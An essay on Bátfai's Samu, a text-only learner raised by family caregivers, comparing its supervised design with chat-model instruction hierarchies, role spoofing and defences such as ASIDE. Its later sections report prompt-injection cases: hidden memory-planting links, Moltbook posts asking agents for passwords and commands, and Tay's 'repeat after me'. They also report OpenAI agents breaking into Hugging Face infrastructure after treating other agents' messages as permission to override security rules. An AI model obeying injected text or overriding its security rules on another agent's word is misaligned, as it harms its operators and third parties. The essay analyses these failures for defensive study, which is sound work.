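The objection about football concerns verification. In answer, Bátfai claimed that Samu meets the five principles of developmental robotics that Stoytchev formulated in *Some Basic Principles of Developmental Robotics* (2009). Stoytchev, a roboticist at Iowa State University, starts from Sutton's verification principle and treats the other four as consequences of it.

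| Principle | What Stoytchev requires | Bátfai's case for Samu |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The system can check for itself whatever it learns | The next sentence shows whether the prediction was right |
| Embodiment | It can act on the world, since checking takes action | The running program is the body, and its statements are actions |
| Subjectivity | What it learns depends on its own senses, abilities and history | Human caregivers are subjective, so their robots are too |
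| Grounding | Checks consist of actions and outcomes that reliably go together | Every predicted sentence has an outcome, good or bad |
| Incremental development | It explores by itself, from what is easiest to check to what is hardest | No separate argument |

Stoytchev gives the claim about embodiment some support, writing that no code runs in a vacuum and that the processor, memory and disk serve as its body. But he requires a body so that the system can do something and observe the result. When Samu predicts a verse, the next verse is the same whatever it predicted. Bátfai's claim is stronger for conversation, because a caregiver's reply may depend on what Samu has just produced. A Samu that talked with the family every day could learn by trial which statements bring which answers, and so gain real knowledge about how the family types.

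Bátfai reaches a defensible conclusion about subjectivity for the wrong reason. Stoytchev's principle of subjectivity is that two robots with different histories will form different ideas of the same object, and that neither can learn what its senses cannot detect. Two Samus in two families would turn out differently, but neither could learn what its written channel cannot convey, a limit Bátfai does not discuss.

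Incremental development is the weakest point. Samu learned seven triplets at a time, but Bátfai's main program controlled when to add more, and he acknowledges that the procedure was not yet really part of Samu. Stoytchev wants the learner to seek out things it can partly predict. He cites an experiment in which sixteen-week-old babies watched a woman's face on a screen, and the face became animated when they kicked. They paid more attention when the face did not respond perfectly. The mental organs of 2017 were a small step in this direction, since they stop learning when their predictions no longer improve.

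That leaves verification and grounding, on which the others depend. Bátfai distinguishes short-term verification, which is the prediction itself, from long-term verification, by which he means understanding a conversation. He calls the long-term kind a naive expectation and leaves open how far apart the two are. Between them he places a score with the candid name of "bogo-relevance":

(value of the prediction − average value of all predictions) / (highest value − lowest value)

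All of these values come from Samu's own networks, so the score measures only how far one prediction stands out from the others. A false sentence will score very high if Samu has read it often enough.

### Does predicting a sentence check that snow is white?

Suppose a caregiver often types "snow is white". Samu learns to predict (snow, is, white) and gets its reward. If the caregiver had typed "snow is green", Samu would have learned that and gotten the same reward, because its predictions are tested only against the next sentence, not against actual snow.

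Sutton (2001) illustrates the difference with a robot that recognizes chairs. The robot may have a detector that responds to the sight of chairs, but people still have to tell it which responses were mistakes. If it can try to sit down and measure how well that went, it can correct the detector without them. Sutton also notes that stating a fact is much easier than checking it. Writing "there is a book on the table" takes a second, but even a partial check involves the sight and feel of picking up the book. A text-only channel can carry the statement but not the sensory experience needed to check it.

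Stoytchev gives the example of a blind person, who can check the statement "this object is soft" by touching the object but cannot check "this object is red". Stoytchev uses the philosopher A. J. Ayer's distinction between strong and weak verification. A statement is verifiable in the strong sense if experience could establish it conclusively, and in the weak sense if experience could make it probable. According to Stoytchev, a blind person who has not touched the object can still verify its softness weakly, because he has the hands to touch it if necessary. He cannot verify "red" in either sense. Stoytchev concludes that a blind robot cannot learn what "red" means. Samu has only a written channel, so it is in the same position with "soft" as well as "red".

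Ayer's wording allows more than Stoytchev's reading of it. Reading is an experience too, and if thousands of people who have looked at snow write that it is white, their agreement makes that probable. Most people know that Antarctica is cold from the same kind of evidence. Stoytchev accepts that writing lets people experience places through the words of others, but he thinks this works only because writer and reader have similar bodies and live in the same world, so the reader could in principle go and look. Samu lacked that overlap, and it also lacked thousands of independent witnesses, because the testimony it received would have come from one household.

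The blind person could also use an instrument, a solution Stoytchev mentions in connection with the compass. People cannot sense magnetic fields, so they built a device that turns the field into the movement of a needle. A device that speaks the names of colours does much the same for someone who can't see. Such instruments could also work through a text-only channel. A thermometer could send its readings to Samu as characters, or Samu could ask a child to bring in some snow and type what happened to it. Samu could then ask a question, get a result and repeat the test, although it would have to trust the thermometer or the child. Bátfai proposed nothing like this, but it would keep the caregivers in charge and remove part of the objection.

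### The case for learning from experience

Sutton later took the objection much further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, written with David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI has learned nearly all it can by imitating people, and that the most capable systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. They point out that an animal has no special channel for messages and hears other animals with the same ears it uses for everything else, while a chatbot takes in almost nothing except messages.

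Much of their argument concerns reward. In the usual method, which they call human prejudgement, an expert reads a system's answer and decides whether it is good. They would rather measure what happens when somebody acts on the answer. For example, an expert can rate a cake recipe by reading it, or someone can bake the cake and report whether it tasted good. Both rewards come from people, but the second also depends on how the cake turned out. By this standard, Samu's reward is even less connected to real outcomes than the expert's, because it depends only on which sentence came next.

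Silver and Sutton say that a system without such contact becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. They imagine one that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago and so explained physical events by spirits. A system trained on texts from 300 years ago would have reasoned in Newton's terms. People moved beyond each of these views by experimenting, which a system that could only read could not have done.

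This matters less for a young learner than for a mature one. Samu was far from the limits of human knowledge, and Bátfai meant to widen its contacts later, so the argument mainly affects how long a supervised stage should last. Silver and Sutton's best examples also come from board games and mathematics, where the rules are exact. They acknowledge that the earlier programs that learned by trial and error did not progress from such closed problems to open-ended ones.

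They acknowledge that a system that acts on its own for long periods gives people fewer opportunities to step in, and that one that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also see some safety benefits. Such a system could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it, people could gradually correct a badly chosen reward, and the time that physical experiments take might slow its progress.

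Sutton and Bátfai disagree most directly about the caregivers. In *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), Sutton complains that systems which depend on people to find their errors will always be "limited in size to what people can monitor and understand themselves". His example is a database that contains the statement "Birds have wings" and cannot check it. Bátfai saw the practical advantage of the written channel in limiting the system to what caregivers can monitor, while Sutton wanted to remove that limit because it keeps systems small and unreliable. Both can be right, in which case a designer has to decide how much ability to give up for supervision.

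### Proofs and programs

In some subjects a learner can check its knowledge through text alone. A mathematical proof in a formal language is a string of characters, and a proof-checking program such as Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. A learner can submit a proof, see the result and try again. It can therefore act and observe the outcome as often as it needs, which is what Stoytchev asks for. A system that writes a program can likewise run it and read the output.

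Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned mathematics this way. The paper on it, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes Lean as an environment that "grounds reasoning". Nature Asia reports that AlphaProof trained on 80 million problem statements that software had translated into formal language. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

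Samu had a modest success of the same kind. Bátfai's *Theoretical Robopsychology* describes experiments in which Samu's learning engine observed nine Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape, and learned to predict which rule each machine would apply next. The hardest took almost ten million rounds of observation and prediction.

Bátfai also proved that a learner that sees the machine's whole tape can identify the rule the machine used from two successive snapshots, unless the tape is blank. If the learner sees only a few cells around the machine's current position, two snapshots may not be enough. On a long row of 1s, for example, a step to the left, a step to the right and no step at all can produce identical snapshots. For the hardest machine, the learner needed to see 12,287 cells on each side. This limit applies to narrow channels in general. Samu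 has a similar problem with snow, because white snow and a family's mistaken belief about snow would put the same sentence into the channel.

A proof checker can determine whether a proof follows the rules, but not whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Similarly, a program that calculates the load on a bridge can run perfectly with the wrong figure for the strength of steel. Formal checking also happens without a caregiver's supervision, because there are too many proofs for a person to read. Reading AlphaProof's hundred million proofs at one a minute, day and night, would take 190 years. The lack of supervision is probably harmless with Lean, which only returns a verdict on each proof and cannot teach the learner to be rude. Running programs is riskier, because a program can delete files or connect to the internet, and then the learner is no longer confined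 to what its caregivers typed.

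## How a learner can tell its caregivers from strangers

A learner that can't check a statement for itself can still consider who made it, which is why Bátfai gave Samu's caregivers their own inputs.

Samu's window shows the current caregiver's name in front of the line where that person types. To hand over the keyboard, the caregiver types three underscores followed by "next caregiver", and the name changes. In Bátfai's example, it changes from Norbi to Nandi. The program that runs the window intercepts any line that begins with three underscores, so Samu does not receive it as speech. Nandi then types "I am Nandi", but Samu does not have to rely on that sentence because the name has already changed.

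Keeping the name out of the conversation prevents a stranger on another input from passing as Norbi by typing "this is Norbi". But the command in Bátfai's example requires no password, so a visitor at the family's keyboard could use it too, and a seven-year-old could easily forget to use it. Bátfai's published learning rule also did not yet use the caregiver's name, so Samu would have learned a false sentence equally well from anyone.

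### Do young children believe everything they are told?

Bátfai cites no research for his claim that children aged two to four accept what their caregivers say "without reservation". The best evidence for it comes from Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*. An adult showed three-year-olds a red cup and a yellow cup and hid a sticker under one of them. She then told some of the children that it was under the empty cup. For the rest, she silently put an arrow on the empty cup. Each child played eight rounds with different pairs of cups and could keep any stickers they found.

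The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look under the other cup, but those who heard the false statement went on believing it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They’re Told* reports that nine of the 16 children who heard the statement never found the sticker. A child who picked cups at random would miss all eight times in only one game out of 256, so the nine were clearly following what the adult said. Jaswal regards this bias toward believing what they are told as a useful shortcut, since parents mostly tell children things they believe to be true.

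In a second experiment, Jaswal and colleagues found that a deceptive speaker misled more children when they could see her as well as hear her. Typing removes both the face and the voice, so the bias might be even weaker on a written channel, but three-year-olds can't read well enough to be tested on this.

When two people disagree, a child has to choose between them, and the choice shows how the child decides whom to trust. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments with 119 preschoolers. In the first, one speaker named things correctly and another named them incorrectly, and the two then gave different names to an object the child had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred the name given by the accurate speaker, but three-year-olds did not. In the second, both age groups trusted a speaker who knew the names of things over one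 who admitted not knowing them.

Neither study involved the children's own caregivers. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, came closer by filming two preschool teachers, one from the child's own school and one from another site. They tested 61 children aged three to five, and at first children of all ages preferred the familiar teacher's names for strange objects such as a toilet flapper. The children then watched the teachers name four everyday objects. The familiar teacher got every name wrong for half of the children, calling a spoon a duck, for example, and the unfamiliar teacher did so for the other half.

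The three-year-olds still preferred to learn about new objects from the familiar teacher, almost regardless of whether she had named everyday objects correctly. Four-year-olds trusted her more if she had been right and lost their preference if she had been wrong, and five-year-olds turned against an inaccurate familiar teacher more strongly. But in the first experiment, which tested 41 of the children, every three- and four-year-old still gave the right name for all four everyday objects, even when their own teacher had called a spoon a duck.

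Results for younger children conflict. *How Children Learn From Others*, Sobel and Finiasz's 2020 review of 63 papers covering 6,525 children, cites one study in which two-year-olds learned new words equally well from accurate, inaccurate and ignorant speakers, and several in which two-year-olds were already selective. Sobel and Finiasz conclude that even the youngest children studied are selective about whose words they learn, and that children later come to understand why some people are better sources. Progress after the earliest ages can be slow. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* combines four studies of 374 children who had to choose between informants with different degrees of error. Four-year-olds chose to ask the more accurate one 51 percent of the time, no better than chance, while seven-year-olds did so 80 percent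 of the time.

A child may also agree with an adult just to be polite. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested a surprising claim for themselves and found it false. Between 29 and 43 percent of them, depending on the experimenter, still endorsed it.

Bátfai's claim is therefore about half right. Three-year-olds readily believe what a familiar adult says about things they don't know. But they don't believe it "without reservation", because they reject statements that contradict what they already know, and by four many also consider how reliable the speaker has been. A child can reject "duck" as the name for a spoon only after learning about spoons from other people and from eating with spoons. Samu had only text to learn from, so identifying the speaker mattered even more for Samu than it does for a child.

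### Ranked messages in chat models

Today's chatbots also need to keep track of who is speaking. Suppose a company builds an email assistant on a language model. The company's standing instructions reach the model in a system message (some developers call it a developer message), the customer's requests arrive as user messages, and the emails themselves come back from a tool, a program that the model can call. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines a message as a piece of content m together with a privilege level ℓ(m), and ranks the levels like this:

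system ≻ user ≻ conversation history ≻ tool

When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. If the company forbids sharing project details outside the organization and an incoming email asks for them, the model should refuse. The same email might be harmless in another context, so the model can't sort messages into orders and information by their wording alone.

Wallace and colleagues proposed this kind of ranking in 2024. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), they trained models on artificial conflicts in which the higher-ranked instruction was the right one to follow. These ranked messages only partly resemble Samu's inputs, because a chat model has finished most of its learning before any of them arrive, and the ranking governs what it does in a conversation. If it mistakes a stranger for the developer, the damage may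 end with that conversation, whereas a learner like Samu would train on the stranger's text and retain what it learned.

Samu and chat models also read the label differently. Samu's window is an ordinary program that looks for three underscores, and nothing anyone types can change what it looks for. In a chat model, software joins the messages into one sequence of tokens, adding special tokens to show where each message starts and who sent it. The model then has to interpret those special tokens. It has learned from examples to give more weight to text that follows a certain one, and it can make mistakes in this as in anything else it has learned.

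A separate input channel would establish who is speaking before the message reached the learner, whereas a mark inside the text is only one clue among many. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clue. A model can go by content, since a short request sounds like a user and a block of structured data looks like tool output, or by structure, meaning the tokens around each message. Only the special tokens are reliable, but models also use the other clues, and text that imitates both the style and the layout of a higher-ranked message generally fools them.

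### How reliably models keep the ranking

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* summarizes two discouraging results from 2025. On IHEval, a test with four ranks of message, models performed much worse when instructions conflicted, and explaining the ranking to them hardly helped. *Control Illusion* found that models responded more to social signs of authority, such as a mention of the CEO, than to the official ranking. Children make a similar mistake when they trust a confident adult, but an impostor can type "CEO" without any effort.

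The best models have since improved a lot. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. In some, a user asked the model to break a rule in the system message, for example by using a forbidden word. In the others, the user's request was innocent and the conflicting instruction was in a tool's output. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction, averaged so that each type of rule counts equally.

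| Model | System against user | User against tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Without a conflict, the models averaged 96.6 percent success in the system-and-user cases and 98.3 percent in the tool cases, so most failures came from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task. A detailed warning about instructions in tool output raised the average success rate in the tool conflicts from 63.4 to 76.2 percent. Models were better at protecting private information (80.3 percent) than at keeping to the requested language or format (49.8 percent), which matters less.

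Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score shows that a model can learn to treat the marks almost as if they were separate wires, at least for the kinds of attack tested. A model with a slightly lower score is less safe than the score suggests, because a stranger can try repeatedly. If a model resists 97.2 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 25 succeeds is 1 − 0.972²⁵, or about one half.

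Smaller open models often follow instructions based on something other than the source's rank, such as position. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of each instruction fixed, changed only how it reached the model, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 models. In one trial, five sources each demanded a different style for the names in a piece of data, and one of the Qwen models followed the tool, which has the lowest rank. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the first won 72 to 95 percent of the time, but across separate messages the later one often won. An operator's policy at the start of the conversation lost most of its conflicts with later lines in every Qwen model, but won most of them in OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which were trained on the ranking.

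Laddha and colleagues also compared a genuine system message with a user message that contained the same policy and only a written label. In tasks about files and tools, when the policy came first in both cases, models followed it less often from the system message than from the labelled user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with or without step-by-step reasoning, so the system role gave the policy no extra authority in these tasks. At most 2.92 percent of the replies that picked a side mentioned the conflict or hedged, so a caregiver who read only the replies would rarely learn that the instructions had conflicted.

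*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon et al., 2026) reports that, of eight models tested, some favoured the system message, some favoured the user and some showed no effect of the channel. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 13 percent of conflicts, although its internal activity predicted which side would win. The researchers raised the figure to 53 percent by adjusting that activity directly. They tried this on only one model and four conflicts, but the result suggests that a model can fail to rank the system message above the user even when it has the information it needs.

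These mistakes have had consequences outside the laboratory. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI agents being evaluated broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some had taken messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages. Bátfai hoped that Samus would one day teach each other, so they would have needed a rule for handling such messages from one another.

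### Building the label into the model

One response is to mark the source of each token in its embedding, which comes closer to giving each source a separate channel. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a token. A conventional model uses the same embedding for "delete" whether the word comes from the developer or from a stranger's email, so it has to infer the source from context. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave each token two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data, which is material the model should process but not obey.

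Each token can have two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data, where the data embedding is the instruction embedding rotated by 90 degrees. The rotation takes the embedding's numbers in pairs and turns each pair (x, y) into (−y, x). If a pair in the embedding of "delete" is (3, 1), it stays (3, 1) in an instruction and becomes (−1, 3) in data. The rotated embedding has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it, so the model can distinguish the two from its first layer onward. The method adds no parameters for the model to learn, and an existing model needs only some fine-tuning to use it. The surrounding software decides which tokens to rotate, so nothing written in an email can cause it to be marked as an instruction.

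To measure the effect, the researchers put an unrelated request either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the request in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE raised this score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with models that had only marks and an explanation in the text. It also reduced the success of hidden instructions in four sets of tests:

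| Test set | Marks in the text | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, new attacks | 45% | 36% |

Zverev and colleagues tested this by giving the hidden request the embedding for instructions and changing nothing else. The model then carried it out almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation caused the effect. But more than a third of the new StruQ attacks still succeeded. ASIDE reliably marks which text is data, and the model still has to learn to act on that. The researchers tested it only on single exchanges and on models of up to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It also distinguishes only instructions from data, so a learner would need further rotations to tell the members of a family of caregivers apart.

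### When the caregiver is wrong

Even a perfect label only establishes who is speaking. *Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019), an early attempt to train an AI agent roughly as people raise children, shows how much a learner can gain if that person is always right. The agent moved around a gridworld, a small simulated map of squares, and asked its "parent" for advice in unfamiliar places. The chance that it asked was pᶠ, where f is the number of times it had already asked in similar surroundings. With p = 0.5, it always asked the first time, half the time after one question and a quarter of the time after two. When it asked, it offered two possible moves, and the parent chose one or rejected both. The parent also compared recordings of the agent's past behaviour.

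In one gridworld, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. An agent that learned by ordinary trial and error drowned about 2,300 times before it learned the best route. An agent that had the parent's comparisons but no advance advice drowned 47 times. A cautious version with p = 0.99 drowned 0.6 times on average and needed about 49 questions.

The agent could also learn to outperform its parent. It showed the parent longer and longer recordings, so the parent only had to recognise a better result, not understand how the agent had achieved it. In a gridworld about watering plants, the parent's own strategy produced about two waterings per round, while an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning produced more than five. The parent's agent eventually did nearly as well as the latter.

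The parent was a program that calculated the correct answer every time. Frye and Feige acknowledge that more realistic tests should drop the assumption of perfect feedback. They designed the agent not to contradict its parent's answers, and this obedience kept it out of the water. If those answers had favored the water, the agent would have learned to walk into it just as efficiently. The agent also had no way to check that the answers came from its parent.

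The adult in the sticker game was a small-scale malicious caregiver, and seeing exactly who she was did not help the children. A dedicated input could make such a person more dangerous, because the learner gives her word more weight than anyone else's. Ranked messages have the same weakness, since a model that follows the ranking perfectly will obey a dishonest developer over an honest user unless another part of its training makes it refuse.

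Samu's inputs included each caregiver's name, so a later version could have recorded who had been right, as four-year-olds seem to do. But the children in the teacher experiment could judge a teacher because they already knew what a spoon was, whereas Samu could only have compared its caregivers with one another. It might have caught one child's joke when the rest of the family disagreed, but if all three children had told it that a spoon was a duck, their father would have looked like the unreliable one.

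## Chatbots that took their cues from the public

Samu never reached the stage at which it would talk with strangers, but other systems started at that stage. Three are well documented: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025, and the programs on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Nobody had raised these systems as Bátfai proposed, so they are evidence about unsupervised exposure and only indirectly about supervision.

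### How a stranger's text can change what a system does

Text can affect a system by three routes, which differ in how long the effect lasts and how people can undo it.

Developers can train the system on the text, which changes its internal numbers, or weights. The effect remains after the text is gone and is spread across many weights, so developers usually correct a bad lesson by training the model further or restoring an earlier copy. Samu learned through changes to its weights, which Bátfai called its soul. The program saved them in a file named samu.soul.txt, so a family could have undone a bad day's lessons by restoring the previous day's file.

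Software can also store the text in a memory, such as a file, and show it to the model again in later conversations. The model's weights stay the same, and a person can open the memory and delete the text. Security researchers at Microsoft found companies using these memories for advertising. A web page has a "Summarize with AI" button whose link contains a hidden instruction for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers counted more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies.

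Or the model may only read the text during one conversation. A stranger's post can then change the reply without altering the weights or the memory. The effect ends when the software stops showing the model that post.

### Tay: repetition or learning?

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. Its engineers had trained it on anonymized public data and on material by professional comedians. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes filtering, stress tests and studies with varied groups of users before the launch. The company expected Tay to get "better and better" by talking with more people. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would also record its conversations to adapt its speech to each person, so the plan included memory and probably changes to the weights.

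A few hours later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Tay was soon posting that Hitler was right. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

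Many of Tay's worst tweets involved no learning. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) explains that a user could type "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever came next. But Tay also wrote some offensive replies without that command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

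IEEE Spectrum takes this reply as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. The reply could equally have come from the original training data, since the public often writes about Hitler. In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) describe Tay as searching a store of recorded conversations and ranking the possible answers, a process that can produce a bizarre match even without trolls. Microsoft could have found out which explanation was right by putting the same question to a copy of Tay saved before the launch, but it mentions no such test in its statement. Tay also contradicted itself within 15 hours, calling feminism a "cult" and posting "i love feminism now". These posts look more like responses to each user's message than a lasting change.

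In its first comment, quoted by The Verge, Microsoft linked the inappropriate replies to Tay's learning. In its statement of 25 March, it instead blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a "vulnerability", which it did not describe.

Tay had been through a kind of supervised stage in the user studies and stress tests, but within a day strangers found a weakness that the testers had missed. Microsoft concluded that developers must improve such systems "with many people and often in public forums", which is nearly the opposite of Bátfai's lesson. Microsoft has a point, because a family that only typed friendly messages to Samu would not have found out how it responded to hostile ones.

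### Grok and an instruction to match the mood

Grok replies to users' posts from an account on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update that was active for 16 hours, in a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company said that old code in the update made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, and that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

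The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that an outdated instruction had slipped into the system message and led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering. On this account, users' posts influenced Grok only as input it read, without changing its weights or a stored memory.

The timing fits xAI's account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Sixteen hours later was about 6 p.m. Eastern on 8 July, and PolitiFact reports that Grok described its earlier posts as an error and condemned Nazism at around that time. This is only mild support, because switching to a different copy of the model could have looked the same from outside. Grok attributed the posts to "an earlier model iteration", which contradicts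 xAI, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence.

Users wrote the extremist posts, but they had written such posts on X before. On 7 July, xAI changed Grok's instructions, telling it to match users' tone. Ranking messages by source would not have helped, because this instruction came from the company, the highest-ranked source. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", an explanation that omits the company's instruction.

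### Moltbook, where agents read one another

Moltbook looks like the discussion site Reddit, but its members are supposed to be AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Most run on OpenClaw, software that wakes them every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. The site later claimed 1.5 million, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them.

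According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), these agents also work as personal assistants and coding tools. A trick that succeeds on Moltbook may therefore reach an owner's files. The owner writes the agent's beliefs and personality into a file called SOUL.md. Unlike Samu's soul, which was a set of numbers produced by training, this file is a page of instructions. A second file, MEMORY.md, provides continuity between sessions. Reading a post doesn't change the model's weights, but the agent may copy part of the post into its memory.

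10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and judged 18.28 percent harmful. Most of these, 12.88 percent of all posts, fell into a "manipulative" category that covers flattery, scare tactics and demands for obedience. A language model sorted the posts, and 10a Labs warns that it may have put too many in this category. The 1.48 percent classed as malicious is a more reliable figure because a security expert reviewed those posts. They urged agents to hand over passwords, run commands on their owners' computers, send traffic through outside servers or install untrusted add-ons, often in the middle of ordinary discussions about running an agent.

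10a Labs counted posts but did not count how many agents obeyed them. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) found passwords and access keys that agents had published on the site, but an owner's careless setup could explain a leak just as well as a trick by another agent.

### How much came from the owners?

Moltbook became famous for agents that claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. Li tried to work out whether agents had started these trends without human prompting, by looking at how regularly each account posted:

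coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps of 4, 3, 5 and 4 hours between posts score about 0.18, as expected from an agent on a timer. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but score 1.3, which suggests that a person stepped in. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 percent above 1. None of the six famous trends began with a clearly regular account. One trend, agents' habit of writing about "my human", came from the site's suggestions for posts.

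Irregular posting is weak evidence of human involvement, because an agent on a laptop also stops when its owner closes the lid. Li's main check is a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. But the paper is inconsistent about what followed. In one passage the human-run accounts returned first, and in another the automatic ones did. The evidence about comments is better. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of them, nearly all on one day. When these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, so one person with a script almost certainly ran all four.

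Other agents' posts seem to have had little lasting influence. Li estimates that the traits of an opening post had a half-life of 0.58 levels of replies if a human had probably prompted it, leaving about 30 percent after one level. For other posts the half-life was 0.72 levels, leaving about 38 percent. *Form Without Function* (2026) likewise finds that the agents' instructions drove much of their behaviour. Firm limits in those instructions changed it overnight, while gentler guidance had little effect.

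Bátfai would have let Samu talk to similar robots only after a childhood with its family, whereas owners could connect an agent to Moltbook on the day they installed it. But his plan was riskier in one way, because what the other robots told Samu would have changed its weights, and one Samu could have passed a false sentence on to the next. A Moltbook agent can do more damage to a computer, but its owner can erase what it has picked up by deleting a few lines.

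### Training a model on Moltbook

Moltbook's posts are public, so later models may be trained on them. Brach and colleagues tested the effect of such training by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on about 232,000 of the posts, and other copies on the same number of Reddit posts. They then gave each copy TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions. Before fine-tuning, the model chose the right answer 36.6 percent of the time.

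| Text used for fine-tuning | Light training | Medium training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook posts | 23.1% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Reddit posts | 20.9% | 21.3% | 21.4% |

Both kinds of text made the model much less truthful, so the damage did not depend on the text being written by agents. The experiment did not test carefully edited text, so it is unclear how much of the drop any similar fine-tuning would have caused. A second model also rated the answers for signs of harmful aims. The average score fell from 93 out of 100 to 80 after medium training on Moltbook and to 75 after the same training on Reddit, but with margins of error of 15 points or more.

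### What caregivers or filtering could have stopped

The table assumes a caregiver who reads each piece of text before the system does. Filtering means removing material from the training data.

| What happened | Route | Would a caregiver have stopped it? | Would filtering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay repeated slurs on command | Reading | Yes | No |
| Tay's reply about Gervais | Unknown | Only if it came from users | Only if it came from training data |
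| Grok mirrored extremist posts | Reading | Yes, by holding back the posts | Perhaps in part |
| Companies planted advertising | Memory | Yes, if the hidden text was visible | No |
| Moltbook posts asked for passwords | Reading or memory | Only if the caregiver saw the trick | No |
| Owners had agents post manifestos | Owner's instructions | No, the owner was the caregiver | No |
| Fine-tuning lowered truthfulness | Weights | Yes | Yes |

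Filtering does little in most of these cases because the text arrived after training. Microsoft had filtered Tay's data, but trolls typed in new material. As a defence, Tay's successor, Zo, avoided politics and religion altogether. It would probably have refused to say whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist, but it would also have refused many harmless questions.

The caregivers in the table would also need to keep up with the volume of messages. Moltbook's members wrote about 2.4 million posts and comments in twelve days. Keeping up would have taken about 210 people, each reading two a minute for eight hours a day. Supervision on Samu's model works by letting very few people write to the system, which would have defeated the purpose of Tay and Moltbook.

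Restricting the channel to text would have made no difference to any row of the table, because the slurs that Tay repeated, the posts that Grok mirrored, the hidden advertisements and the requests for passwords were all text. Tay also accepted pictures. According to Neff and Nagy, it invited users to send selfies for it to comment on, and Microsoft apologised for inappropriate "words and images".

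## Language models trained on filtered text

Researchers can test how filtering affects language models by training several from scratch. The models share the same design, train on the same amount of text, and take the same tests, and only the content of the text varies. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to a controlled trial of a sheltered upbringing. The public chatbots offer no such comparison, because nobody trained a second copy of Tay and kept it away from strangers. Like Samu, the language models take in only text, but a program checks it instead of a caregiver, and the models have no dedicated caregiver input.

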